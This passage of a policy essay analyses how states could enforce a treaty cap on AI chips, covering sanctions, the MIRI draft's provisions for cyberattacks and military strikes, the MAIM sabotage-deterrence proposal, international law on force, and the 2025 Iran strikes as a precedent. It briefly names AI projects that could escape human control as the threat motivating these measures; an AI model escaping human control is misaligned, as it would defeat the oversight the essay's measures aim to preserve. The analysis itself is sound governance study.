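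Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would do better to hide its chips in a mine or an ordinary industrial building than at sea. Trucks could deliver the equipment without attracting attention, and technicians could walk in. Members would therefore learn more from watching power supplies, purchases and people than from searching the sea.

### Pressure without force

Members that found an excessive stock of chips could begin by cutting off the supply of replacement parts. Optical transceivers, the plug-in parts that turn electrical signals into light for the cables between chips, fail often in large clusters, and long training runs would become less reliable without replacements. But a government could stockpile transceivers as well as chips, and Chinese companies are among the largest makers of them. The chips themselves fail too slowly for the stock to shrink much within a few years.

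The next step would be sanctions. MIRI's draft lists frozen assets and an appeal to the UN Security Council, in addition to the trade and visa measures it proposes for reluctant countries. MIRI would also have members arrest people who did banned AI research, even if they had moved to a non-member to do it. Miller found that American sanctions deterred nuclear programmes but rarely stopped those already under way. This suggests that the pressure would come late, because a state that has built up a large stock in defiance of the members has already accepted much of the harm that comes from defying them.

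Slow pressure could also endanger the agreement. MIRI warns that members with their own chips might abandon the limits and join the race if they doubted that anyone could stop an outside project. To keep to the limits, they would need to believe that stronger measures were available.

### Protective actions under the MIRI draft

Article XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues lets a member take stronger "protective actions" if there is credible evidence that any state, member or not, is working towards superintelligence or is about to start. These include cyberattacks on the project, seizure of chips, and military strikes on hardware or buildings. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, except in an emergency.

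A member that acts must publish a statement explaining the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping. The member may not annex territory, seize resources or try to change the government. Other members promise not to retaliate. A country that has left the agreement can still be a target.

A single member could decide to attack, and the Executive Council would review the attack only afterwards. If the council ruled by consensus, as it does for challenge inspections, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. A non-member that was attacked would have no vote.

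The evidence could also be ambiguous, because the same chips can run a bank's software or train a prohibited model. A large stock shows only what a state could do. The draft's test is whether activities are "aimed at" superintelligence, yet it also counts keeping an unmonitored cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents as a violation. A hostile member could cite an ordinary data centre as evidence of a dangerous project.

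Scher and colleagues reply that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty contains. They argue that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent and lets the treaty set limits on it. This is a fair argument for writing down the rules between members, but it is weaker for a non-member, which would have to trust its rivals to apply those rules honestly.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

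*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, each major power knows that its rivals would sabotage any AI project that threatened to give it dominance or to escape human control, so none starts one.

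Members could turn to sabotage and escalate it in steps. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists cyberattacks, tampering with a model, and in extreme cases the destruction of data centres or chip factories. It argues that an arrangement relying on sabotage is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and disrupt it.

Both conditions are doubtful. Unlike a missile launch, which is unmistakable, a dangerous training run looks like a permitted one from outside. Members may not even find a site with a few thousand chips. The rivals would also have to agree roughly on which projects were intolerable. Even then, an attack might achieve little, since a developer can keep copies of a model in several places and resume training from the last saved version.

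*Against racing to AGI* (2025) generally favours deterrence, but warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain as a deterrent. It calls that situation dangerously unstable.

Whether a strike on a nuclear-armed state could ever be worth the risk depends on three uncertain probabilities. Treat a nuclear war and an AI catastrophe as equally bad. Striking lowers the total risk only if

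chance that the project causes a catastrophe × chance that the strike prevents it > chance that the strike leads to nuclear war.

If the first figure were 10% and the second 50%, the strike would be justified only if the risk of nuclear war was below 5%. For someone who put the danger from the project at 1%, that risk would have to be below 0.5%. People who disagree about the danger of AI will therefore disagree about the strike, even if they agree on the military facts.

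Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they advocate attacks. They say they are analysing a situation that may soon exist between major powers anyway, as earlier strategists did with nuclear weapons. But they also propose ways to stabilise it, so critics can reasonably ask whether it would be stable. Their proposals include agreeing in advance on the steps of escalation and building data centres far from cities. These would reduce misunderstandings and deaths, but they would not help a government that could not tell what its rival was training.

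MAIM fits a rivalry between the United States and China better than it fits the enforcement of a cap on smaller states, where the threat would be one-sided. A Gulf state, for example, could not credibly threaten American data centres in return. Most of the rich countries left outside the agreement would have no nuclear weapons if China joined, but if China stayed out, using force to uphold the cap would mean attacking a nuclear power.

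### What international law allows

A treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it, under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A non-member would therefore break no law by owning a million AI chips, regardless of Article I of the MIRI draft. The limits could bind a non-member if they became customary law, which applies to states generally, but governments would first have to follow them widely and consistently, believing they were legally obliged to.

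Members of an AI agreement may control their own companies, but trade law limits export bans. Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) prohibits members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) from banning or restricting exports to one another, with some exceptions. One exception, Article XXI, allows measures that a government considers necessary for its essential security, if they concern nuclear materials or military supplies, or are taken during a war "or other emergency in international relations".

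The United States holds that each government judges for itself whether an emergency justifies restricting trade. WTO panels have rejected that view since 2019, when a panel in a case about Russian limits on Ukrainian transit traffic decided that it could check whether an emergency existed. An export ban aimed at a hostile military power would probably pass that test more easily than one aimed at a friendly country that merely declined to regulate AI. Members could also invoke Article XX, which permits measures necessary to protect human life if they do not discriminate arbitrarily. Clear terms for readmission would help their case.

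In practice the WTO could do little to stop members from imposing a trade ban. China filed a complaint against the American chip controls in December 2022, but the controls remained in force. The WTO's appeals body has lacked the judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can block the ruling by appealing. The surest legal basis for a ban would be a UN Security Council resolution, which takes precedence over trade obligations.

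The rule on using force is much stricter. The UN Charter prohibits force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", but building a data centre is not an armed attack. Many governments and lawyers also accept force against an attack that is about to happen. Far fewer accept it against a danger that might develop later. In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor.

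Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence could arrive too quickly for anyone to wait. That may be a good reason to change the law, but relying on it now would stretch the present law a long way. Members also could not give themselves a right to attack outsiders by agreeing to one, and their promise not to retaliate would bind only the members.

Even a cyberattack that caused no physical damage could be unlawful. A state may normally break an obligation to another state as a countermeasure only if that state has broken an obligation first, and a non-member doesn't break one by having a data centre. The Security Council could authorise action, but Britain, France and Russia could each veto it even if the United States and China agreed.

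### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025. Nine days later American aircraft and missiles hit Natanz and Fordow, where Iran enriched uranium, and facilities at Isfahan. Fordow lies deep inside a mountain, and the United States used its largest conventional bombs against it. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire on 24 June.

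The attacks badly damaged the sites, but estimates of how long they delayed Iran's nuclear programme varied. An early American intelligence assessment, leaked to the press, put the delay at a few months. The Pentagon later said one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Getting a few centrifuges working again is much easier than restoring the whole programme.

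The strikes also left outsiders knowing less about Iran's enriched uranium. Before them, Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. In July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites, but in November the agency still could not verify where the enriched uranium was or how much had survived.

A stock of AI chips would present a similar problem. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so servers holding 10,000 H100s weigh about 160 tonnes, and a small convoy of lorries could move them. A trained model is even easier to move, since it fits on a few storage drives. Members that bombed a data centre might not know what its owner had moved beforehand.

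In other respects chips are an easier target than centrifuges. Most data centres stand above ground and depend on a visible power supply. Nearly every country would also struggle to replace destroyed AI chips without foreign suppliers, whereas Iran can make its own centrifuges. If members kept refusing to sell chips to such a country, a strike could set it back for longer than the strikes on Iran did. China is an exception, because it could replace its losses from its own factories.

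Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. It was also a member of the NPT and had inspectors in the country until the war, and their findings gave its attackers a baseline record of sites and quantities. Members of an AI agreement would have no such record for a state that had never joined, so they would choose targets with less information and find it harder to tell afterwards what they had destroyed.
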